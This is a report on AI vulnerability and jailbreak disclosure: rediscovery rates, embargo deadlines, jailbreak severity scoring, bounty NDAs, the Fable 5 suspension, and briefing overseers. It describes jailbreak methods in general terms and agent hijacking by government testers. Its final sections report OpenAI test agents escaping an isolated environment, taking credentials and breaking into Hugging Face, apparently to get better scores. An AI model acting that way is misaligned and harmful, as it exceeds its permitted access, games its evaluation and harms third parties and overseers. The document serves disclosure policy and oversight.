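*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered, with rates of 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The 15% to 20% a year mentioned earlier came from the paper's first version. The researchers lowered their figures after finding they had counted some duplicates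 generated by Google's automated testing and some repeat reports from the same person.

Their data may understate or overstate the rediscovery rate that matters to users. Few people report a flaw once a patch is out, so later discoveries are mostly missing, as are those by attackers. Some records are also incomplete. Two teams independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. On the other hand, many of the people who report browser flaws look for them to earn rewards, and software that attracts less attention may see fewer rediscoveries.

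In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of RAND, a policy research organization, studied 207 exploits, and the flaws behind them, that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Other people found and made public 0.87% of the group's secret flaws over 90 days, 5.7% over a year and 40% over the full 14 years. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

Part of the difference comes from what the two teams counted. Herr and colleagues counted a second private report to the vendor, while Ablon and Bogart counted only flaws that became public. If a foreign intelligence service had found one of the 207 flaws and kept quiet, the RAND figures would not include that discovery. They are therefore weak evidence of how often attackers secretly know about the same flaw.

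### What changed in 2026

Open-source maintainers described much more overlap between bug reports in 2026. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the public oss-security mailing list, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once. In the same discussion, the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that different groups were reporting the same Linux kernel flaws within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, mentioned up to three reports of one issue within two days.

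Experiments support these impressions from busy people. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether cheaper AI models could find 95 published flaws that a more specialized AI system had already found in real software. The models had to identify the exact flaw, not just the right file or type of error. With four passes over the code, six of the ten model families found at least 50 of the flaws, and the best result was 65. No single pass found most of the 95. Spreading the passes across different models helped, because each missed some flaws that others found.

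*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI agents on finding newly introduced flaws. The best four each found about three in four. All eight together found only one more flaw than the top four together, and they missed 23, far more than expected if their mistakes were independent. So if one good agent finds a flaw, others probably can too, but the flaws they all miss may stay secret much longer.

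Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, provides some evidence on the other side. But the tools could still agree on most real flaws, because findings can include false alarms, and there is no reason to expect two tools to produce the same one. Bagnall noticed that Samba's invalid reports all seemed to be "invalid in their own ways".

Rediscovery also doesn't mean that an attack will follow. In VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026, attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*). Most people who rediscover a flaw may be researchers who report it, but a vendor can't know whether the next finder will be one of them.

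### What a shorter deadline gains

A simple model shows why the rediscovery rate matters so much to the choice of deadline. Suppose the chance of rediscovery is the same every day. If a share *r* of flaws is rediscovered within a year, then:

chance of rediscovery within *t* days = 1 − (1 − r)^(t/365)

The table compares a case in which other people find 15% of flaws a year, the low end of the first estimate by Herr and colleagues, with a hypothetical case in which they find half of all flaws within 90 days.

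| Length of secrecy | 15% rediscovered in a year | Half rediscovered in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.6% | 10% |
| 30 days | 1.3% | 21% |
| 45 days | 2.0% | 29% |
| 60 days | 2.6% | 37% |
| 90 days | 3.9% | 50% |

At the old rate, cutting the period from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery by less than three percentage points, a small gain for a change that would leave many vendors without a finished patch. In the second case, the same cut lowers the chance by 29 points. Nobody has shown that the true rate is now that high, because the 2026 evidence measures how much searchers' findings overlap, not how that overlap builds up over months. But 90 days would look long even at a rate well below that.

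Rediscovery doesn't happen at a constant rate. In data from Herr and colleagues, other people rediscovered 10.2% of Chrome flaws within a year. A constant rate would imply 0.9% in the first month, but the real first-month figure was 6.9%, nearly eight times as high. For Android it was 13.9%. Some of this early peak may occur because people stop reporting a flaw after the patch comes out. But if the peak is mostly real, even a 30-day deadline arrives after most of the danger of rediscovery has passed, and the vendor needs a fix or a temporary protection within days.

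### Faster fixes and exposed users

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) examines the same trade-off from the vendor's side. In its economic model, a public body sets the period of secrecy and a vendor decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays for the engineers, while its customers bear much of the damage from attacks, so it tends to patch later than would be best for everyone. A shorter period of secrecy pushes it to patch sooner. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that giving the vendor more time does not always produce a better patch.

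The cost falls on users whose vendor misses the deadline. Suppose that vendors would normally take 120 days to fix a flaw. Under a 60-day deadline, some of them finish in 60 days and the rest still take 120. Count each day with a secret, unfixed flaw as one unit of risk, and each day with a public, unfixed flaw as *k* units. Without the deadline, each flaw costs 120 units. With it, a flaw costs 60 units if the vendor is on time and 60 + 60k if it is late. If a share *m* of vendors is late, the average cost is 60 + 60mk. The deadline therefore reduces the total risk only if:

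m × k < 1

If a public flaw is ten times as dangerous per day as a secret one, a deadline does more harm than good once more than 10% of vendors miss it; if the ratio, *k*, is only two, that threshold rises to half. More rediscovery makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret, which lowers *k* and strengthens the case for deadlines. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a related conclusion using a model of vendors, users and a hacker, in which disclosing flaws by releasing updates can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws, as AI increasingly allows.

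But AI also makes public flaws more dangerous, which pushes *k* back up. Joos (2026), reporting on the same VulnCheck research, writes that for half of exploited flaws, the first confirmed attack now comes within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 days a year earlier. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The share of late vendors could also be high. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard showed that 680 open-source projects had received reports of 5,087 flaws and patched 629 of them, or about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so this does not mean that 88% of maintainers miss their deadlines. But if even half of maintainers missed a 30-day deadline, the deadline would reduce risk only if a public flaw were less than twice as dangerous per day as a secret one.

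### The oss-security debate

Maintainers argued about these issues in the oss-security discussion that Jeremy Stanley started on April 28, 2026. Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, which were receiving a flood of reports from people using AI. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find the reported flaws and to stop embargoing them.

Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, arguing that maintainers should treat AI-found flaws as already public because a model that can find a flaw for an honest researcher can also find it for a criminal. Clemens Lang, who works on encryption at Red Hat, added that independent groups were already reporting the same flaws during embargoes. Tarreau went further, writing that "Embargoes now play against security", since users remain exposed to anyone who happens to find the same problem. He releases fixes quickly and leaves unnecessary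 details out of their public descriptions.

Greg Dahlman objected that AI-found flaws differ in how much they cost to find. A small model on a home computer can find some of them, while others might take a company like Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. *HoF-Bench* suggests that the difference in cost is smaller than this implies, because cheap models found most of its flaws again. But those models were searching code known to contain a flaw, whereas an attacker first has to choose where to look. A hint can remove that difficulty. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw once he knew roughly what it was about.

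Dahlman's stronger argument was that dropping the embargo forces the maintainers who write the fixes to treat every report as an emergency, without reducing their work. AI has reduced the effort of finding flaws much more than the effort of repairing them. A later participant, posting for a company called ROI AI, similarly argued that publishing reports adds time pressure and helps attackers.

Much of the disagreement is about whether secrecy slows repairs. Stanley said it did, because his teams were struggling to handle so many reports in private and public reports would let more volunteers help. He said the strain was also causing accidental leaks. Bachmeyer made the same point in May, arguing that it is hard to justify delaying a patch through an embargo when other people may already know about the flaw. This argument works best for projects with many capable volunteers. If a project has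 one tired maintainer, a public report may attract more attackers but no extra help.

Bagnall pointed out that embargoes are still useful because they let many organizations release a fix at the same moment. This matters more now that AI helps attackers turn a patch into an attack. A project could accept that others probably know about a flaw and still spend a few days coordinating the release.

The discussion did not produce a common rule. Stanley decided to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful about putting embargoed information into public AI services. The Linux kernel developers made a clearer change. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed treating any flaw found with ordinary AI tools as public. Tarreau thought this was "only 99.9% true", since a skilled user might occasionally find something nobody else would. The volume of reports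 supported Torvalds's proposal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years.

The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* requires anyone who finds a flaw with the help of AI to treat it as public. They should not publish the reproducer (the code or instructions that trigger the flaw) and should mention only that one is available, so that maintainers can ask for it privately. For flaws that are still secret, the kernel team will normally hold back a finished fix for at most seven days.

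### Deadlines and overseers

The kernel rule is a useful precedent for telling overseers about a flaw without giving them the exploit. If kernel developers can discuss an unfixed flaw on a public mailing list, it is hard to justify never telling a director or trustee about one.

Rediscovery also weakens the leak argument. On the assumptions used earlier, telling three less discreet directors about a flaw that only five people know raises the chance of a leak by about 1.5 percentage points. But a leak does extra harm only if no attacker has already found the flaw. If there is a 50% chance that one has, telling the directors adds only about 0.75 points to the chance that an attacker learns of it. This applies mainly to flaws that outsiders can look for. Anyone with an account can search a public chatbot for jailbreaks, but a weakness inside a developer's private network is harder for outsiders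 to find, and figures from open-source software are of little use for estimating how likely they are to find it.

The more basic problem is that there may be no deadline for disclosing a flaw that a developer finds in its own model or network. The Anthropic and OpenAI policies described above cover flaws in other people's software. With its own flaws, the developer is both the finder and the vendor, so no outsider is waiting to publish. It can keep extending the secrecy, which is what deadlines were meant to prevent. Embargoes became acceptable largely because they end, and open-ended secrecy towards an overseer lacks that safeguard.

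A developer could solve this problem without publishing anything by committing to tell its overseers about any serious flaw within a set number of days, whether or not it has a repair. Project Zero's reason for ignoring whether a flaw has been fixed applies well here, because people can argue for months about whether retraining has fixed a jailbreak. Its reason for ignoring severity does not apply, because overseers have limited time and need to hear about the flaws that could change a decision.

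Anthropic's dashboard also offers a way to check that a developer is not hiding old flaws. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can confirm that they match. An AI developer could give its evaluators a similar list of its own unfixed flaws. But the evaluators would need to receive each hash when the developer learned of the flaw, because the dates on Anthropic's list come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was published.

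## Handling unfixed jailbreaks

Developers can't easily tell when a jailbreak is fixed, and this affects how long it should stay secret. A developer can usually make a jailbreak less likely to work but can seldom rule it out, so it has to decide what success rate is low enough to count as fixed.

### Why a repair is rarely complete

Many repairs rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic reported that the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. This was a big improvement for jailbreaks, although a software patch that let through one attack in 23 would be a failure.

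The danger that remains at a 4.4% success rate depends on what the attacker needs. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of working, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 16 tries, while an attacker who needed answers to five questions in a row would get all five in about one run in six million. Neither figure is realistic, because a method that gets past a safeguard once is likely to do so again, and a developer can close the accounts of people who keep trying. A success rate also means little unless the developer says what it counted as a success.

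New jailbreak variants are a further problem. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's defenses in which attackers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. If those attempts had been a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the true success rate would almost certainly be below 1 in 60,000. But attackers also invent new methods. CNAS dates the result to January 2026. The next month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, developed a new way to attack closed models.

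Developers also change the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a change in August 2026 reduced the number of biology questions Claude Fable 5 passed to a less capable model by about 85%. Many people with harmless questions no longer had them passed on, but a developer needs to test its old jailbreaks again after any change like this.

One jailbreak method may also work on several companies' models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes research in which one of the two combined simple techniques that were already public and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks.

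The harm a jailbreak can do depends on the model behind the safeguard. A prompt that gets useless chemistry out of a weak model may get a workable recipe out of its successor. An old jailbreak can therefore become much more serious when a developer launches a new model.

Open-weight models raise the hardest problem because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download and run. A developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the old copies, so "fix deployed" in the six-event model may never happen. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, may withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, especially when nobody can feasibly patch the model.

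### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed sharply about how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was meant for a small number of trusted security partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and described it in a report, which reached the US government. Neither of Anthropic's two main posts on the episode names who passed the report on.

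On June 12 the government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

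In that first statement, Anthropic said the technique had found a small number of minor software vulnerabilities that were already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The company concluded that the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could easily get elsewhere.

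Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, agreed. Willison (2026) quotes an *Atlantic* article in which she called the behavior "the model working as intended" for cyberdefense. Moussouris said that Anthropic was not paying her, but she had read the report because Anthropic chose to show it to her. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government acted. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial reason to call the finding minor.

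Anthropic fixed the jailbreak by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of the UK institute, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and the model returned the next day.

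Anthropic also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks in future and to let officials test the safeguards it builds in response. It will give officials early access to its most capable models too, which Fortune (2026) interpreted as an effort to avoid further release delays. Anthropic said it would report jailbreaks "quickly" but set no deadline, and it made the promise to the government, not to its own overseers.

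The government, like a director who hears about a jailbreak from outside the company, knew that a safeguard had failed but had no agreed way to judge how much that mattered. Anthropic's comparison with other models was the most useful fact in the dispute, and the company could have explained it to officials or a director without revealing the prompt.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

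| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a big time saving for experts | Nothing beyond what existing tools provide |
| Breadth | The method works for many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack needs little effort or prompting skill | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
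| Discoverability | The method is public or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

The assessors add up the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the final level but never lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when, for example, a fix is unlikely soon or the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with other open findings.

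The fourth axis, discoverability, creates a problem for overseers because keeping a jailbreak secret lowers its score. If the jailbreak leaks, its discoverability goes from zero to the maximum, although the model is as vulnerable as before. A director who sees only the final level cannot tell a mild jailbreak from a dangerous one that few people know about. The four separate scores would be more informative.

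The level also needs a date, because a jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, the Java flaw that became public in 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. Today the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0, since every scanner can detect the flaw.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon technique would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it, if Anthropic's tests are right. That score makes sense for a single jailbreak, but when a method works on several comparable models, each developer could point to the others' models as tools that attackers already have and give its own jailbreak a low score. An overseer should therefore ask whether the comparison models were working normally or had been jailbroken too.

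### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer researchers a concrete way to report jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The companies' terms vary considerably with the type of risk.

| Channel | What it covers | Reward for a jailbreak | Can the researcher publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | $50,000 | Not without OpenAI's consent |
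| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Paid | Not without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber program | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI disclosure programs | Ordinary security flaws, not jailbreaks | None | No jailbreak program |

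OpenAI's biology bounty began as a contest for each new model. In the spring 2026 round, a researcher had to find one prompt that would make GPT-5.5 answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI made the program permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). That is less than a third of the $172,000 it will pay for an exceptional flaw in its ordinary systems (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

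Researchers must apply to join these bounty programs and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the agreement covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's weapons bounty has similar terms, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a clause that bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without express consent. They also say it isn't clear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

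Some secrecy is justified, because a method that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen could do great harm if it became public before the developer fixed the flaw. But unlike the embargoes Householder describes, these agreements have no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements now protect developers' reputations more than the public.

The agreements also affect oversight. They bind the researcher and leave the developer free to brief its own board. But a researcher who thinks the company has underrated a jailbreak cannot raise it with a trustee or outside evaluator without permission. The company also grades the report, usually against criteria the researcher has never seen. Its overseers therefore depend on management to tell them about the jailbreak and how serious it is.

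Anthropic's cyber program, which it opened after the Fable dispute, is much more like traditional CVD. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, and researchers are free to report the same method to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic was more open about cyber risks because of government pressure. The timing supports their explanation, but cyber risks also differ from weapons risks. Software vendors can patch the vulnerabilities that a jailbroken model finds, while instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous after the developer has fixed the model.

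Anthropic's ordinary security bounty excludes jailbreaks and gives an email address for reporting them instead. Anthropic asks participants not to reveal even that a flaw exists without its written permission, but it promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organizations.

### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

Google objects to disclosure programs for jailbreaks, saying that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers that users report bad answers through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, but they could only flag a response, with nowhere to describe the method behind it, and they got no acknowledgment from Google. They also dispute that fixes require such efforts, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples.

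Google is right that some weaknesses take a long time to train away. That is a reason to lengthen the embargo or to avoid promising a fix by a certain date, but it does not explain why a researcher should have no suitable place to report a dangerous jailbreak. Barton-Cooper had a similar experience with SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 he sent a universal jailbreak there, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

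Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how common such exclusions are. They took company names from the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories and removed duplicates to get 264 vendors. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy in the standard file where websites list security contacts, on the main bug bounty platforms, through web searches and on the vendor's own site.

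They found no disclosure channel at 96 of the vendors (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Two researchers separately classified a sample of 100 passages from these policies and mostly agreed, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Jailbreaks were in scope only 27% of the time, compared with 90% for model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by studying its answers. These percentages describe only the minority of vendors that took a position, since few mentioned AI at all. The researchers also linked 320 public AI incidents to the vendors in their sample. Most concerned harmful or false content, while the policies mostly covered technical flaws.

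The study gives a small app maker the same weight as OpenAI. Many of the 264 vendors probably build on other companies' models and could pass on a report of a jailbreak but not fix it themselves. The study also predates Anthropic's cyber program. The study is therefore better evidence about the AI industry as a whole than about the few companies whose models could do the most damage.

### Private reports from governments and competitors

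Government testers can report flaws to developers more directly. In 2025 CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent and got past the product's protections about half the time. It told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problems within one business day.

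That speed is probably a poor guide to how fast developers can fix jailbreaks in general. CAISI's attack depended on ordinary software vulnerabilities, and an engineer can stop such an attack by patching one of them. The closest comparison for a jailbreak is the Fable case, in which Anthropic needed up to 18 days to build a new classifier, have the government test it and get the controls lifted. Neither case shows how long a developer takes when no government is waiting for an answer.

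UK AISI works with developers more continuously. OpenAI says that UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, with weekly rounds. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

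OpenAI and Anthropic already discuss unfixed jailbreaks with two governments. These arrangements are voluntary, but they weaken any claim that a developer cannot safely discuss such flaws outside the company. The institutes are specialists with secure systems, so their example doesn't prove that every trustee should receive the same material, but a trustee needs much less of it.

Developers can also warn each other about jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The forum has brokered an agreement for sharing such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a jailbreak known to one company usually reaches the others.

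### Proposals for a shared system

Researchers have proposed several ways to improve reporting, which differ mainly in how much control they leave with the developer. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, an adaptation of coordinated vulnerability disclosure for AI. They defined a flaw as any unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope the developer has set for its model. The developer must therefore state what the model is for, so that people who report flaws can compare its behavior with that purpose. They also proposed an independent panel to settle disputes.

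*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, called for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers and a way to pass reports on to everyone affected. Legal protection matters because testing whether a model will produce harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use.

In 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a more modest plan, *From bugs to bypasses*, with suggested principles for developers that want to run their own bounty or disclosure programs for safeguard bypasses. According to Professional Security, they drew on the NCSC's disclosure toolkit and on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they hoped such programs would help keep safeguards effective after a model's release.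 The plan leaves grading and timing to the developer.

FLARE-AI, a tool that Longpre and colleagues released in 2026, lets a researcher fill in one form and send the report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. The team consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Researchers wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted a lot of detail. Existing forms have between 7 and 53 fields. FLARE-AI has 6 required fields and shows further questions only when they apply.

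Someone still has to decide which recipients need to see an unfixed jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give that job to an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC. It would vet researchers, grade their reports against a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, researchers could publish their work and collect a reward funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were, and how long they took to fix.

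Directors and trustees could use those figures to check what management tells them. But a central collection of working jailbreaks would be an obvious target for attackers, so the clearinghouse would need better security than most nonprofits have. Developers may also be reluctant to take part for legal reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help someone suing it for negligence. The same fear could discourage management from briefing a board in writing.

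In the meantime, they want developers to narrow their NDAs. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. The proposal does not include telling the developer's own board or trustees, but adding them would be a small change.

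### When to call a jailbreak fixed

A developer that says it has "fixed" a jailbreak might mean that it blocks the exact prompt in the report, or that it also blocks the variations its own staff could think of. The strongest claim is that outside testers spent a stated amount of effort trying to revive the method and failed. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for Fable 5 covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it is evidence of a good repair but doesn't show how the classifier would handle a different approach.

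Reports would be clearer if they stated how often the method and its known variants still work, on which version of the model, and who tested this and when, instead of just calling the jailbreak "unfixed". "Unfixed" could then mean that the rate is above a limit the developer set in advance. Setting the limit early matters because a company about to launch a model has a strong incentive to decide that the current rate is acceptable.

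The embargo can then have two parts, one of which covers the jailbreak's existence, its severity and the state of the repair. That part should end on a fixed date, as Project Zero's deadlines do, because a complete fix may never come. Transluce treats universal jailbreaks like ordinary security vulnerabilities and generally publishes within 60 days of telling the developer, unless both agree to wait and the developer is making a real effort. Transluce may also warn other developers whose models are probably vulnerable.

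The other part covers the prompt and any dangerous answers it produced. A fixed publication date is much harder to defend for this part. Publishing the prompt does little to protect users of a hosted model, and a prompt that works on an open-weight model may remain dangerous for as long as people keep copies of the model. Transluce may publish less detail than it gives the developer. It may also keep some attack prompts to itself, so it can check whether the developer has repaired the general weakness or only blocked the examples it received.

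Evidence that attackers are using a jailbreak should speed up warnings to other developers and to overseers, but it is a weak reason to publish the prompt. Developers of hosted models can search their own records for that evidence. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days partly for this purpose. But if a report arrives two months after attackers first used a method, the earliest attacks will no longer be in the records. A developer that reports finding no misuse should therefore state the dates its search covered.

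### What an overseer can use without the prompt

Most decisions about an unfixed jailbreak depend on a few facts that reveal little about how to carry it out.

| Fact | What it helps an overseer decide | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Severity on each axis, with a date | Whether to delay a launch or restrict access | Secrecy lowers the score, and a new model can raise it |
| Coverage: which kinds of harmful request it unlocks, and how often | Whether to restrict one capability or the whole model | A low rate for the reported prompt may hide a high rate for its variants |
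| Models affected, including other companies' | Whether the next model will inherit the weakness, and whom to warn | A widely shared weakness can look harmless |
| Time since the developer first knew | Whether the repair has stalled | The count restarts if staff record each variant as a new jailbreak |

Suppose a safety committee learns two weeks before a launch that a universal jailbreak still gets biological answers from the new model in 12% of attempts. Staff have known about the jailbreak for 70 days, and nobody outside the company has tested the latest fix. Knowing the wording of the prompt would not help the committee choose whether to postpone the launch, ask for tighter limits on biology questions or bring in an evaluator.

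If that briefing leaked, it would probably help attackers less than the PHP hint helped Chainguard. Attackers already assume that jailbreaks exist, and Anthropic has said publicly that people will probably find universal ones. The briefing should still leave out which safeguard fails and what style of prompt defeats it, because either detail would narrow an attacker's search.

An outside evaluator who has to vouch for the repair needs more information than a director does. To confirm the success rate, the evaluator has to try the jailbreak and invent variants of it, which requires the prompt and often details of the safeguard.

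## Infrastructure weaknesses and breaches at AI developers

A developer's own staff usually find and fix the weaknesses in its private network. When they do, no outsider sets a deadline for disclosure, so what overseers learn depends almost entirely on management.

### The developer's own systems and its suppliers' products

If the weakness is in something the developer built or configured itself, there is normally no embargo, because only the developer knows about it. The developer can tell its board the day it finds the problem or tell nobody for a year.

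Publishing a flaw in a supplier's product early would expose all of the supplier's other customers, so the developer has to respect the supplier's embargo even when it would like to explain itself in public. If the supplier gave the warning, the developer may tell a director only if the supplier's terms allow it. If the developer found the flaw, it is the finder in CVD terms and can propose terms that allow it to brief its safety committee. The developer can often leave out the product's name anyway, because a director can act on the news that an unfixed flaw in a supplier's software gave test agents control of a shared research service without knowing which software it was.

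In the summer of 2026, many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one set of credentials for Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software packages. OpenAI could change this arrangement of its own without asking anyone. Artifactory itself also had flaws, and only its maker, JFrog, could repair those for everyone who used it.

The case also weakens the assumption that flaws in a private network stay secret. According to OpenAI's technical report, a test agent took control of a machine it was supposed to be isolated from on July 9, and a second agent independently did the same later that night. Outsiders may be unlikely to rediscover an internal weakness, but capable agents running inside a developer's network have a chance to search for it.

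### What changes after a breach

After a breach, at least one attacker already knows about the flaw, so the usual argument for an embargo no longer applies. Secrecy can still stop other attackers from copying the method. It can also protect the investigation, because intruders who learn that someone is watching may delete records, switch to accounts that nobody has noticed, or hurry to copy what they came for. The first reason mostly disappears once the company has fixed the flaw, and the second once investigators have saved the evidence and removed the intruder.

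Neither is a good reason to withhold the news from a director, although it may affect how the company delivers it, since an intruder who can read the company's messages can read a briefing sent through them. In the July incident, for instance, the agents obtained working credentials for their victim's internal messaging platform.

People affected by a breach also have a claim to be told about it. Customers whose passwords an intruder copied need to change them, and companies whose systems the intruder reached need to check their logs. A weakness that nobody has exploited has no such victims, so a company that records a breach as a weakness can avoid telling the people affected, as Uber did in 2016.

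### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It had reduced the safeguards on both to measure their full abilities. Agents running these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. They apparently did this to get better scores.

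| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet from the test environment |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems |
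| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and tells the company |
| July 21 | OpenAI admits its role publicly |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff present a reconstruction at Black Hat, a security conference |
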